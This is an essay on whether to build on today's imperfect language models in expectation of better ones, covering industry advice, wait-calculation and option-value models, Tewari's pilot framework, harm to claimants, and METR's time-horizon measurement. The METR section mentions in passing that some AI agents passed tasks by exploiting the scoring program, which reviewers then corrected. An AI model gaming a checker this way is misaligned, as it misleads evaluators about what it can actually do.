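# Building on imperfect language models in the expectation that they will improve

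## The argument for building now and what it assumes

A language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, learns from large amounts of text to produce text or code in reply to instructions. Companies, hospitals and individual programmers build products and internal tools on these models, usually paying the maker for each use. The models have well-known flaws. They may present a false statement as fact (called hallucination), stray from the goal during a long task, or handle a request correctly one day and wrongly the next. Many builders start anyway because they expect the next model, or the one after it, to lack the flaw that holds their project back.

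Builders seldom use a language model on its own. They put software around it, called a scaffold, which can include standing instructions, checks on the output and a fixed order of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives the example of a calculator that a system can use for arithmetic. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task with many steps. It runs a command, receives the result and continues from there.

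The frontier means the best models available at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Claims that models are improving fast usually rest on benchmark scores and often describe the growth as exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double.

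Suppose, as an invented example, that the best model today succeeds at tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length doubles every six months. The task length would reach two hours after six months, four after a year and eight after eighteen months. In general, a quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every d months is x₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. If the doubling time were twelve months instead of six, the model would take three years to reach eight-hour tasks, rather than eighteen months.

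### The argument in its proponents' words

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much-quoted version of the argument in April 2024 in a podcast interview, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*. He said a startup building on AI can either "assume the model is not going to get better" and build small products on top of the current model, or assume that models will keep improving at the same pace. He thought "95 percent of the world should be betting on" improvement but that a lot of startups had bet against it, and he predicted that OpenAI would "steamroll" them. If a product exists to patch a weakness of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, customers have no reason to buy it once a successor fixes that weakness.

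Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested that investors test a company by asking whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite it. "Honestly, these models are not that good," he said, but he expected them to become very good soon.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, put the advice more concretely in February 2026. "We build for the model six months from now," he said on a podcast by the startup investor Y Combinator (transcribed by Versolexis). He tells founders to look for work that models do badly today, because he expects the models to get good at it. He warns that a founder who builds for today's model will "get leapfrogged by someone else building for the next model". His evidence comes mostly from Claude Code itself, which wrote a tenth or a fifth of his code (he has given both figures) when it was released in February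 2025 and all of it by that November.

Others in the industry hold much the same view, with different time horizons. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke of "model maximalism". *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, from Lenny's Newsletter, explains this as building for abilities that are just emerging and putting little work into scaffolds that make up for present limits. According to Metacast's transcript, Weil expected a better model within two months and told developers whose products are right at the edge of what models can do to keep going. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the corporate-card company Ramp, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that Ramp builds for three to six months ahead, and his advice for something that does not work yet is "just ship it and wait".

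Altman and Cherny both sell models. OpenAI had revenues of more than $2 billion when Altman spoke, and Cherny counts Salesforce and NASA among Anthropic's biggest business customers, as Fortune (2026) reported. A seller earns money from every project that runs on its models, including those that later fail, so it loses little by advising people to start too early. Sengottuvelu is a buyer and in that respect a more credible source, though he was talking to Cherny on Anthropic's own website. However, the sellers see the next model before anyone else does. Their financial interest does not refute the argument, but it is a good reason to examine the premises one by one.

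### Five assumptions

None of these speakers sets the premises out. Put in order, they seem to be these:

- Pace: models keep improving fast.
- Relevance: the improvement covers the flaw that holds this project back.
- Timing: the improvement comes before the costs of an early start grow too large.
- Carry-over: what the team builds now benefits from the better model.
- Head start: starting now yields something that waiting does not.

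Suppose a company wants to sell insurers an agent that reads a claim file and drafts the decision, a task that takes an experienced claims handler eight hours. Today's models succeed at one-hour tasks of this kind. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every six months, the company needs the model of eighteen months from now.

If the assumption about pace is wrong and growth stops at two hours, the product never works. Altman stated this condition when he said startups will be happy if "AI progress keeps going the way that we think it's gonna go".

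A failure of relevance is harder to notice, because reported results for models keep improving. The length of task that models can complete may grow as predicted while an agent still misquotes one insurance policy in fifty, which no insurer will accept. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as a system's property of consistently performing its intended function under the conditions for which it was designed, and this can stay the same while the average benchmark score rises. The same model can also be good enough for one project and not for another. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny agreed with critics that coding is solved only "for the kinds of coding that I do", on fairly simple programs. He said the model still makes mistakes for customers with very large and complicated programs.

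A company can run out of money before the model it needs arrives, even if its forecast is perfect. If the claims company has money for twelve months, it will close six months before the model arrives. Weil, Sengottuvelu and Cherny name horizons of two to six months, and a project that needs three doublings differs from one that needs half a doubling. Sengottuvelu acknowledges that although Ramp tries to build for later models, its product has to work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

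Proponents' own accounts weaken their case most on the question of whether work carries over to the next model. The claims company might spend its first year on a scaffold that cuts each file into one-hour pieces and joins the results. If a new model could then handle the whole file at once, the scaffold would only get in the way. Cherny estimates that a scaffold may improve performance by 10 to 20 percent, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. He says a team can build the scaffold and later rebuild it, or wait and get the improvement without that work. He advises treating all scaffold as "technical debt", the programmers' term for work that someone will have to undo later, and reports that no part of Claude Code is more than six months old. Sengottuvelu says Ramp repeatedly removed its scaffolds as models improved and no longer needed them.

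So the advice to build early comes, in the same interview, with a warning that much of what one builds will be worthless in half a year. The two are compatible only if something besides the scaffold remains useful. For the claims company, that might be a collection of real files with the right answers, secure connections to the insurers' records, or a sound idea of what claims handlers will tolerate. Eric Olson, who runs Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, was more optimistic in his reply to Altman. He argued that a product starts as a thin layer over somebody else's model and thickens with design, features and services, and that "as that technology that you rely on improves, so does your product" (Olson 2024, *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will 'steamroll' AI startups*). That is false for the parts of a product that compensate for a weakness in the model, but plausible for the rest.

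If any one of pace, relevance, timing or carry-over fails, expected improvement gives the company no reason to start now. Even if each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). They are not independent, however, and what makes one more likely can make another less likely. Faster progress makes good timing more likely, but it also makes scaffolds obsolete sooner and lets a late starter catch up sooner.

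The argument has to assume that starting early gives a company an advantage over rivals that start late. Suppose everything else goes well and the claims company has a working product in month eighteen. A rival that did nothing for seventeen months can pick up the new model and build the same product in four weeks, having spent far less. Starting early is worthwhile only if the company has gained something the rival cannot get in four weeks, such as insurers under contract or staff who have seen the many ways a claim can go wrong, and if that gain is worth more than the extra year and a half of costs.

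Cherny warns about being leapfrogged, and Sengottuvelu remarks that a team building for today's models may be too late by the time it ships. Both assert that starting early gives an advantage, but neither measures it, and Olson describes a case that weakens the claim. The copywriting tool Jasper ran on OpenAI's models before most people had heard of them and reached a billion-dollar valuation. Then ChatGPT gave users the same function directly, and Jasper's revenue fell. The models had improved at the very task Jasper sold, but its early start did not protect it. The value of a head start also depends on who is building. A startup in a crowded market may need one to survive, while a hospital that wants help with its paperwork can wait two years and buy whatever exists then.

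People often confuse this argument with another case for building now that needs no forecast. Altman told Garry Tan of Y Combinator, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that there would be a huge amount to build "even if the models got no better", because existing products use only a small part of what existing models can do. The five assumptions matter to a project that does not work yet, but the builder of one that works on today's model can ignore pace, relevance and timing and ask the ordinary questions about cost and customers.

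### Building, piloting, deploying and waiting

"Start now" can mean building, piloting or deploying. Building means writing the software, connecting the data and collecting test cases while nobody relies on the result. A pilot is a limited, reversible trial that teaches an organisation something before it commits. Deployment puts the system into use where its errors affect real users or operations. Waiting means leaving the project alone for now, but an organisation can still test new models in the meantime. Cherny gives every new model a set of tests, and Sengottuvelu wants his staff to know where the current models fail so that they can try those problems again at the next release. A few days of such testing will show whether a flaw is gone.

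If the claims company has good grounds to think that the model will stop misquoting policies within a year, that forecast may justify building now, since the company would lose only its own time and money if the forecast were wrong. It may also justify a pilot on claims that insurers have already settled. It cannot by itself justify deployment, because the model's current errors would affect people whose claims go through the system this month.

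"Just ship it and wait" treats these choices as one, but the people who talk this way often act more carefully. When Anthropic's Fable model came out, Sengottuvelu had it write a large piece of code for Ramp's internal testing system, well away from the product. He ran that code in shadow for several weeks, alongside the existing system and without replacing it. He looks for uses where he knows the worst that could happen and it is minor. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for four or five months before its release because they were not sure it was safe, Cherny said on Lenny's Podcast, according to Versolexis's transcript. A person there still reviews code after the model has written and checked it. These firms build in the expectation that models will improve, but they decide what to deploy based on what they have tested.

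### Who bears the errors

If the claims agent misreads an old file in a pilot, the company loses an afternoon, but if it misreads a live claim, a family may not get the money to repair its roof. The family never chose to bet on next year's models, has no share in the profit if the bet succeeds, and may not know that a model read the file. A founder can reasonably accept many errors that harm only the company for the sake of a better product later. When the errors could harm other people, the founder needs their consent or a check that catches the errors before they affect those people.

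Most of the proponents' evidence comes from coding, where mistakes are relatively easy to catch before they do harm. The programmer usually sees the code and can test it or throw it away. Bad code does sometimes harm the public, but there are several chances to stop it first. Advice on medicine or benefits often goes straight to a person who cannot check it, so building early may do a lot of harm there even though it did little in coding.

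Delay can also hurt people. In the 20VC interview, Altman described a company with an AI medical adviser that pressed OpenAI to hurry, telling him how many people were dying for every day he delayed. This is a serious argument where people would otherwise get no medical care. But the company was asking for a better model, and deaths from delay are a reason to deploy the current model only if it already does more good than harm.

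The interviewer, Harry Stebbings, asked whether a growing company could keep releasing imperfect products, and mentioned the 8 percent fall in share price that followed Google's launch of its chatbot Bard. Altman thought it could if it set the right expectations. But a fall in share price is a cost to the builder, and a warning helps only the person who reads it, so telling an insurer's staff that the agent is experimental does not help the family with the damaged roof.

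### Two opposing views

Some critics say that builders should wait, because later models will do the same work better and more cheaply. In One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, Ethan Mollick describes a starship crew on a 12,000-year voyage being overtaken by faster ships that launched later. Others doubt that the improvement is useful, since gains on benchmarks may not carry over to real work or reduce errors. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel asks what the ability to solve open problems in mathematics adds for someone who wants a taco recipe.

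These critics disagree with each other as much as with Altman and Cherny. Those who advise waiting accept that models will improve fast but deny that early starters keep anything of value, while the doubters question whether the improvements will be relevant. Evidence that benchmark scores are rising faster than before therefore strengthens the case for waiting and does not answer the doubters.

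## Models of when to start: waiting, piloting and committing

The case for waiting rests on a calculation that predates language models. The overtaken starship in Mollick's essay comes from *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006), in which Andrew Kennedy worked out when travellers should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, if ships keep getting faster. He describes an incentive trap in which no one has a reason to leave as long as they expect a faster ship to overtake them. He found that the trap ends, because there is one best departure date, and a crew that leaves before or after it arrives later than it could have.

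Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes Kennedy's assumptions that the journey would take 12,000 years at the starting speed and that the speed of travel doubles every hundred years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer, which is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

### The wait calculation

The same reasoning works for any job that goes faster as the tools improve. Let C be the number of months the job would take with today's tools, and let the speed of the tools grow at a steady rate g, so that after t months they work e^(gt) times as fast as now. (If speed doubles every d months, g is ln 2 divided by d, or about 0.693/d.) A team that waits t months and then does the whole job with the tools of that day finishes at

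T = t + C × e^(−gt)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. At the beginning a short delay shortens the work by gC months for every month of waiting. Later it saves less, because there is less work left to shorten. The best moment to start comes when one more month of waiting would save exactly one month of work, which means gC × e^(−gt) = 1. Solving for t gives

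t = ln(gC) / g

If C is smaller than 1/g, the logarithm is negative and the team should start at once. If C is larger, the team should wait, and the job will take exactly 1/g months once it starts, whatever its original size. Kennedy's figure of 145 years is 1/g for a doubling time of a century.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues derived this rule for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They were at least half joking, but the algebra is sound. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, which puts 1/g at 26 months. A calculation that needs less than 26 months on today's machine should start today, because any delay would make it finish later. One that needs 41.2 months should start after a year's wait, and will then finish about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

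Suppose a software project would take twelve months with today's language models, and better models double the speed of such work every four months. Then 1/g is 5.8 months. The project is longer than that, so the team should wait 4.2 months and then work for 5.8. It would finish at month 10.0, two months sooner than if it had started at once. With a doubling time of seven months, 1/g is 10.1 months, so the team should wait 1.7 months. It would then finish at month 11.8, only about five days sooner than if it had started at once.

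These gains are small, and they depend on a forecast. If the team waits 4.2 months and the models turn out no better, it finishes at month 16.2 instead of 12. Suppose the forecast is either right or completely wrong and the team sticks to its plan. Waiting then gives an earlier finish on average only if the forecast has at least a 68 percent chance of being right. In the seven-month case, the chance has to be at least 92 percent. Kennedy acknowledged this weakness in his own argument, warning that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change. *Simulations* (2012), a physics text with the same calculation, similarly cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

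Even people with a long record to study disagree about the rate of improvement. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) fitted a curve to vehicle speeds from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found that speed doubled every 15 years, whereas Kennedy had assumed every 100. At Heller's rate, Kennedy's travellers should leave in about 137 years and would arrive 158 years from now instead of 780. An error in the departure date matters far less than an error in the growth rate. Under Kennedy's own rate, a crew that waits 690 years instead of 635 arrives only about ten years later.

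### When the project can change models on the way

A reader of One Useful Thing, commenting on Mollick's essay, objected that a starship crew cannot change engines, but a team whose software sends requests to a language model can often switch to a newer one. Projects already under way can adopt each new model, the reader wrote, and keep their understanding of the problem, their data and their tests.

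The formula changes accordingly. If the team always uses the latest model, then at month s it works e^(gs) times as fast as at the start. By month T it has done (e^(gT) − 1)/g months' worth of work, measured at today's speed. Setting this equal to C gives

T = ln(1 + gC) / g

For the twelve-month project and a four-month doubling time, the team that starts at once finishes at month 6.5, while the team that waits the optimal time finishes at month 10.0. With a seven-month doubling time, the team that starts at once finishes at month 7.9. No delay can help here, because the early starter also gets the later speed and keeps all the work it has done, whereas Kennedy's travellers carry nothing over.

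Most projects fall between these extremes, including the training of language models. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) asks how long a developer should spend training one model before a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, overtakes it. The answer is again 1/g, which is 3.6 years counting only the improvement in chips and 1.2 years counting improved training methods too. When budgets that grow every year are also counted, it falls to 6.5 months if the developer can change nothing after the start, or 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run but has to keep the original training method, a case added in May 2026. Partial carry-over therefore justifies an earlier start, but not as early as full carry-over would.

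Epoch AI, their research group, later recalculated the limit for chips and methods together as 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. The range comes from uncertainty about how fast chips and methods improve, even though Epoch AI has unusually good data on both. Few companies planning a product will know their own g as precisely.

Sevilla and colleagues also mention, but do not study in depth, the case of a developer that rents its machines and can split the work among many of them. Such a developer should wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent many machines at once. Most builders also rent their language models, so a publisher that needs a large archive translated by next December, and can run thousands of translations in parallel, has little reason to begin in January.

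The order of tasks also matters. Suppose six of the twelve months go to work that better models do not speed up, such as negotiating with insurers for access to their records, and the other six go to programming, which becomes twice as fast every four months. If the team programs first, it finishes at month 12, or a little sooner if it switches models on the way. If it negotiates first, it starts programming at month 6 with tools 2.8 times as fast, takes 2.1 months, and finishes at month 8.1. Another reader of One Useful Thing had applied this reasoning to a novel, spending six months on plot summaries, character descriptions and notes on the invented world, and leaving the scenes for whatever model would exist when those were ready.

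### Mollick's application to AI

In January 2024, Mollick suggested in One Useful Thing that anyone starting a long project related to AI should do an informal wait calculation. They would estimate how long the project will really take, how much AI could improve by then, and how much time the better AI would save. They would also consider whether AI might do the whole project, or change its purpose, before it ends.

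Mollick's evidence is two of his own projects that he thinks could have waited. One was a board game, designed with Justin Gary, that led teams through the steps of generating ideas. A good session produced a dozen or more ideas in an hour. After GPT-4 came out, Mollick wrote a prompt that has the model follow similar steps and return a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. The other project was software for building business simulations. His group at Wharton Interactive put great effort into developing it, and prompts could now largely replace it.

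Mollick then partly retracts this, saying that his team could never have written those prompts without first learning to build such games by hand. The two statements are consistent because the team could have waited to build the toolkits, but not to learn how to teach through a game. He calls the danger of putting things off a "learning trap" and advises against taking wait calculations too seriously.

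However, what a company learns by starting early gives it an advantage only if latecomers lack that knowledge. Another of his readers argued that moving first gave older machine-learning products a strong advantage because early users supplied data that improved the system. The reader thought that with products built on language models, any gain from a company's own data is small compared with the gain from waiting for the next model. The reader gave no figures, but it is worth asking a company that expects a lasting lead from its early users whether their data will help it more than the next model would.

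Mollick and his critics all talk about speed, but the measurements they would like to use are of task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. METR's long-run estimate is that the time horizon doubles every six to seven months. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), explains why it would be a mistake to use that figure in the formula as the doubling time of working speed. A model with twice the time horizon may need a person to step in half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour. Turning a time horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. Kwa adds that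 some tasks, where errors are damaging and hard to spot, are not worth automating until the success rate reaches 98 percent or more.

The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon makes a project only 1.2 times as fast, and that the horizon doubles every four months. Then 1/g is 22 months instead of 5.8, and the twelve-month project should start today even if it can never switch to a newer model. If it can switch, it finishes at month 9.6 instead of 6.5. Anyone who argues for a delay from a chart of time horizons also needs to measure how much faster the actual work gets.

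The formula also does not fit a project that today's models cannot do at all. The insurance agent from the earlier example cannot work until month eighteen, however long the company spends with a weaker model, but the company can choose when to prepare. If preparation takes five months, starting in month thirteen is early enough, and only a head start could justify paying for the thirteen months before that.

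### The value of keeping a decision open

The wait calculation assumes that the growth rate is known. Economists have another argument for delay, which is based on uncertainty and doesn't require the technology to improve.

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 today. Next year it is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60, so its average value will still be 110. Investing now gains 10. A company that waits a year can invest if the value rises, gaining 60, and not invest if it falls, so it gains 30 on average. Waiting is better even though the project's average value doesn't rise, because the company invests only if the outcome is good. Option value is the value of keeping a decision open until more is known.

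McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out a general rule for when to make an irreversible investment whose benefits and costs fluctuate over time. They found that, for reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs rather than invest as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. Their 1982 working paper gives an example that can be checked by hand. The interest rate is 2 percent, and the benefits have no tendency to grow but fluctuate by about 14 percent a year. If a project's benefits exactly equal its costs, investing today would bring the company no net gain, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

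McDonald and Siegel (1982) open with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the park permanently, but a government that waits can still build it next year. They therefore say that the benefits should exceed the costs by a margin before the government builds. They count lost recreation among the costs, although the visitors who lose it don't make the decision. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, extended the theory to many kinds of business decision and described investors as waiting for information that is better but never complete.

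McDonald and Siegel's main condition is that a company can't always get its money back, because otherwise waiting would have no value. Someone who spends a weekend on a prototype gives up almost nothing, so option value is not a reason to delay it. It becomes a reason to wait when a company rewrites its procedures around a model, retrains its staff or signs a contract for several years. The opportunity must also still exist later. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product rivals can copy, or suddenly make worthless with a better version. In their equations, a higher risk of such a collapse has the same effect as a higher interest rate, lowering the margin that the investor should wait for. Cherny's warning about being leapfrogged therefore fits the theory, but how much a company should hurry depends on the probability of being leapfrogged, which he does not give.

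### Tewari's model of deploying, piloting and waiting

In McDonald and Siegel's model, an investor can only invest or wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds the option of running a pilot and allows for an AI system already in use to gain from later models.

There are two dates, now and later. Today's frontier has the value m. The later frontier, M, is unknown today and has the average μ, which is higher than m. The company's capability, k, covers its data, its procedures and the skill of its staff. If the company uses today's frontier, it earns A × k × m in a period, where A is the size of the opportunity. Deployment costs I, which the company cannot recover. A discount factor δ, at most 1, converts later money into its value today.

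The central quantity is ρ, the upgrade capture: the share of the frontier's later improvement that a deployed system gains without a new round of deployment costs. At ρ = 0 the system stays at today's level, and at ρ = 1 it gets the whole improvement. The three choices are worth

- Deploy now: D = Akm − I + δA(k + d) × [m + ρ(μ − m)]
- Wait: W = δ × the average of max(AkM − I, 0)
- Pilot: P = −p + δ × the average of max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)

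A company that deploys now earns money in both periods, and what it learns by operating the system raises its capability by d. A company that waits earns nothing now, sees the later frontier, and then deploys only if that is profitable; the "max" represents this option to decline. A pilot costs p and brings in no revenue, but it raises capability by ℓ before the company makes the same decision.

For example, let A, k and m all equal 1, I equal 1.5 and δ equal 0.9, and suppose for now that the company learns nothing from deploying (d = 0). The later frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so it averages 2. Deploying now is worth 1 − 1.5 + 0.9 × (1 + ρ), or 0.4 + 0.9ρ. A company that waits will deploy only if the frontier reaches 3, when it earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × 1.5 = 0.675. Deploying now is better only if ρ is above about 0.31. The table adds a pilot that costs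 0.2 and raises capability by 0.5, and shows results for different forecasts.

| Later frontier | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot | Deploying beats waiting if | Deploying beats the pilot if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 0.4 + 0.9ρ | 0.45 | 1.15 | ρ > 0.06 | ρ > 0.83 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.4 + 0.9ρ | 0.675 | 1.15 | ρ > 0.31 | ρ > 0.83 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.4 + 1.8ρ | 1.35 | 2.50 | ρ > 0.53 | never |

The first two rows have the same average forecast, but uncertainty makes waiting more valuable and leaves the value of deployment unchanged. Tewari proves that this holds generally and that uncertainty never makes a pilot less valuable. A company that deploys is exposed to both the good and the bad outcome, so only the average matters to it.

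In the third row, both possible outcomes are 1 higher, so everyone expects better models. The hurdle for deployment rises from 0.31 to 0.53, because a company that waits gets the whole improvement, while one that has already deployed gets only the share ρ. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. It is a more direct objection to Altman's advice than any doubt about progress. Even if a founder is right that the next models will be much better, committing to a system now may be a mistake if that system will gain little from them.

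Faster progress does not always raise the ρ above which deployment is the best choice. Tewari's numerical experiments use different values, including a smaller starting capability (0.8) and a higher deployment cost (2). For an expected later frontier of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4, the published results imply thresholds of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.73 respectively. The threshold falls at first because progress gives the deployed system something to gain, then rises because the pilot becomes more attractive. Tewari presents this U-shape as a feature of the chosen numbers, not as a theorem.

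The pilot beats waiting when it costs less than the value it adds to the later decision. In the example with outcomes of 1 or 3, that limit is 0.675, so the company could pay more than three times the assumed cost of 0.2 and still do better than by waiting. But this result depends on ℓ. Tewari points out that if a pilot ends in a polished demonstration and the company learns nothing it can use with another model, ℓ is near zero and the pilot is worth almost nothing. In a useful pilot, the company answers questions that will still matter after the model changes, such as who owns the process, which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure quality.

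People who say "just ship it" would reply that companies learn more by deploying. In Tewari's equations, if deployment raised capability by 0.5, as much as the pilot does, it would beat the pilot in the middle row of the table at any ρ above 0.22, rather than only above 0.83. So a good part of the disagreement between Sengottuvelu's slogan and Tewari's title is over a factual question, how much a company learns from live use that it could not have learned from a trial.

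### What Tewari leaves out

Competitors enter the model only as a loss subtracted from the value of waiting or piloting. In the middle row, a delay that costs the company 0.28 in lost customers would make deployment better than waiting even at ρ = 0. For deployment to beat the pilot at ρ = 0, the loss would have to be 0.75, three quarters of what the system earns in its first period. These figures show how valuable a head start must be to justify immediate deployment, but not how valuable it is, because that depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. Tewari leaves that interaction to later work.

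The equations include no penalty for modularity, Tewari's word for designing a system so that parts such as the model can be replaced, although it takes engineering time and can make a system slower. They also treat the frontier as a single number, so they cannot represent a model that gets better at long tasks but not at quoting policies. The value of ρ is assumed throughout, and only evidence on how much work survives an upgrade could replace that assumption. Claude Code shows why ρ is hard to guess, because it has obviously gained from each new model, but only because Cherny's team keeps rebuilding it, and gains that a company has to pay for again do not count towards ρ.

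An extension to continuous time gives McDonald and Siegel's rule again. With the discount rate of 10 percent and the expected growth of 2.5 percent a year that Tewari uses there, the value of a deployed system should reach 1.9 times its cost before the company commits if the frontier fluctuates by 20 percent a year, and 2.9 times if it fluctuates by 40 percent. The formula works only if expected growth is below the discount rate. If the frontier's value to a company doubled every year, there would be no finite threshold and the company would wait for ever, which is an endless version of Kennedy's trap. Real companies avoid this because opportunities expire, rivals arrive and growth slows down.

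Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and enterprise software, and discloses that the subject could affect investments the author may hold. Such an investor benefits when companies run pilots as well as when they deploy. The affiliation is no reason to doubt the algebra, since the equations are easy to check and the proofs are short, but it makes the limits of the paper's numbers more important to remember. They are illustrations chosen to show all three policies, not estimates from any company, so they cannot be used to judge how often a pilot is the best choice in practice.

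### The cost of errors until someone fixes them

Tewari's equations include only the company's own surplus. They leave out the harm that errors do to other people, which could be the largest item for the insurance agent.

Suppose the agent decides 100 claims a day and misreads one policy in fifty, and each misreading costs a family $1,250 on average. The harm is then $2,500 a day. If the optimists are right and better models halve the daily harm every six months, it will be 2,500 × 2^(−t/182.5) dollars after t days, and the total over all future days will be 2,500 × 182.5 / 0.693, or about $660,000. If the error rate never falls, the harm will be about $910,000 every year.

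Improvement therefore turns an endless loss into a finite one, which supports the build-now argument. But half of the $660,000 loss falls in the first six months, before the first halving is complete. A company that deploys six months later, with the better model, avoids about $330,000 of harm. To justify deploying now, those six months of use would have to be worth more than that, or about $1,800 a day. If switching the system on costs nothing, the best day to start is when the daily benefit overtakes the daily harm. With a benefit of $1,250 a day, that happens after six months.

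The trouble with this sum is that it sets one person's gain against another's loss, since the families pay the $2,500. Some claimants gain if the agent settles their claims sooner, and the calculation should include their gain, but they are mostly not the people whose claims the agent misreads.

If the insurer or the software company must compensate the families, by law or by contract, the harm becomes one of its own costs and changes its decision. In the middle row of the table, suppose errors in the first period cost claimants 0.3, against earnings of 1, and errors in the second period are the same whether the company deployed early or late. A company that pays for the errors should deploy rather than wait only if ρ exceeds 0.64, while one that does not pay will deploy if ρ exceeds 0.31. Between those two values, deploying early benefits the company but leaves it and the claimants worse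 off in total. A pilot on settled claims harms nobody outside the company, and once the 0.3 is counted, deploying is never better than piloting, whatever the value of ρ.

The six-month halving is also the least certain number in the calculation. It is a forecast about errors, and the length of tasks that models can complete is weak evidence for it. The calculation assumes a constant number of claims. If the company doubles the number of claims every six months while the error rate halves, the harm stays at $2,500 a day. If the error rate does not fall, the harm exceeds the whole predicted total in less than nine months. A company that deploys because of such a forecast should decide beforehand what error rate it expects at month six, and switch the system off if the actual rate is higher.

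## Trends on test tasks: how fast measured capability grows

These calculations all need a figure for the speed of improvement, and people who argue for building early usually take it from METR's chart of time horizons. METR first published the chart in March 2025 and has revised it several times. The doubling time it shows has fallen from about seven months to less than four. Founders who use that figure need to know how METR calculates it, because time horizons measure something narrower than "AI capability".

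### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a fixed set of tasks. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

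METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people usually try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 29 percent of the tasks, METR got no usable time and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The contractors know no more about a task than the AI agent does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

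Next, METR puts the model into a scaffold, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Staff review suspicious runs and correct the scores of agents that passed by exploiting the scoring program. The agent's own working time doesn't count toward the horizon. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended.

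The last step reduces more than a thousand runs to one number. Agents nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a minute or two, and succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to these results, in which the success rate falls from near 100 percent to near zero as the logarithm of the time people need rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

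Let p be the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and let h be the 50 percent horizon. The curve is then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds are h divided by t, so a task half as long as the 50 percent horizon has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 percent chance of success. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For other slopes, the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

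Real slopes are close to this. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the LessWrong forum. The ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a slope of about 0.8.

The task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is a quarter of the length at which it succeeds half the time, so at any given length an 80 percent success rate arrives two doublings after a 50 percent rate. Suppose the insurance agent would succeed half the time after the three doublings it needs. At six months per doubling, a company that wants it to succeed four times out of five must wait thirty months instead of eighteen. At the 98 percent that Kwa mentions, the odds of success are 49 to 1, so the delay is 5.6 doublings, or almost three years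 on top of the eighteen months.

The 98 percent figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the range where METR has enough tasks to check it. METR declines to report a horizon at 99 percent because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the 50 and 80 percent trends, since those two are very similar. That is reasonable, but a similar growth rate would not remove the delay.

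A model with a 50 percent success rate also tends to either succeed or fail consistently on a given task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60 percent that METR's curve would predict if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task will therefore seldom succeed if it is run again. But a builder can quickly find out which of a project's tasks an agent can do by trying it on them.

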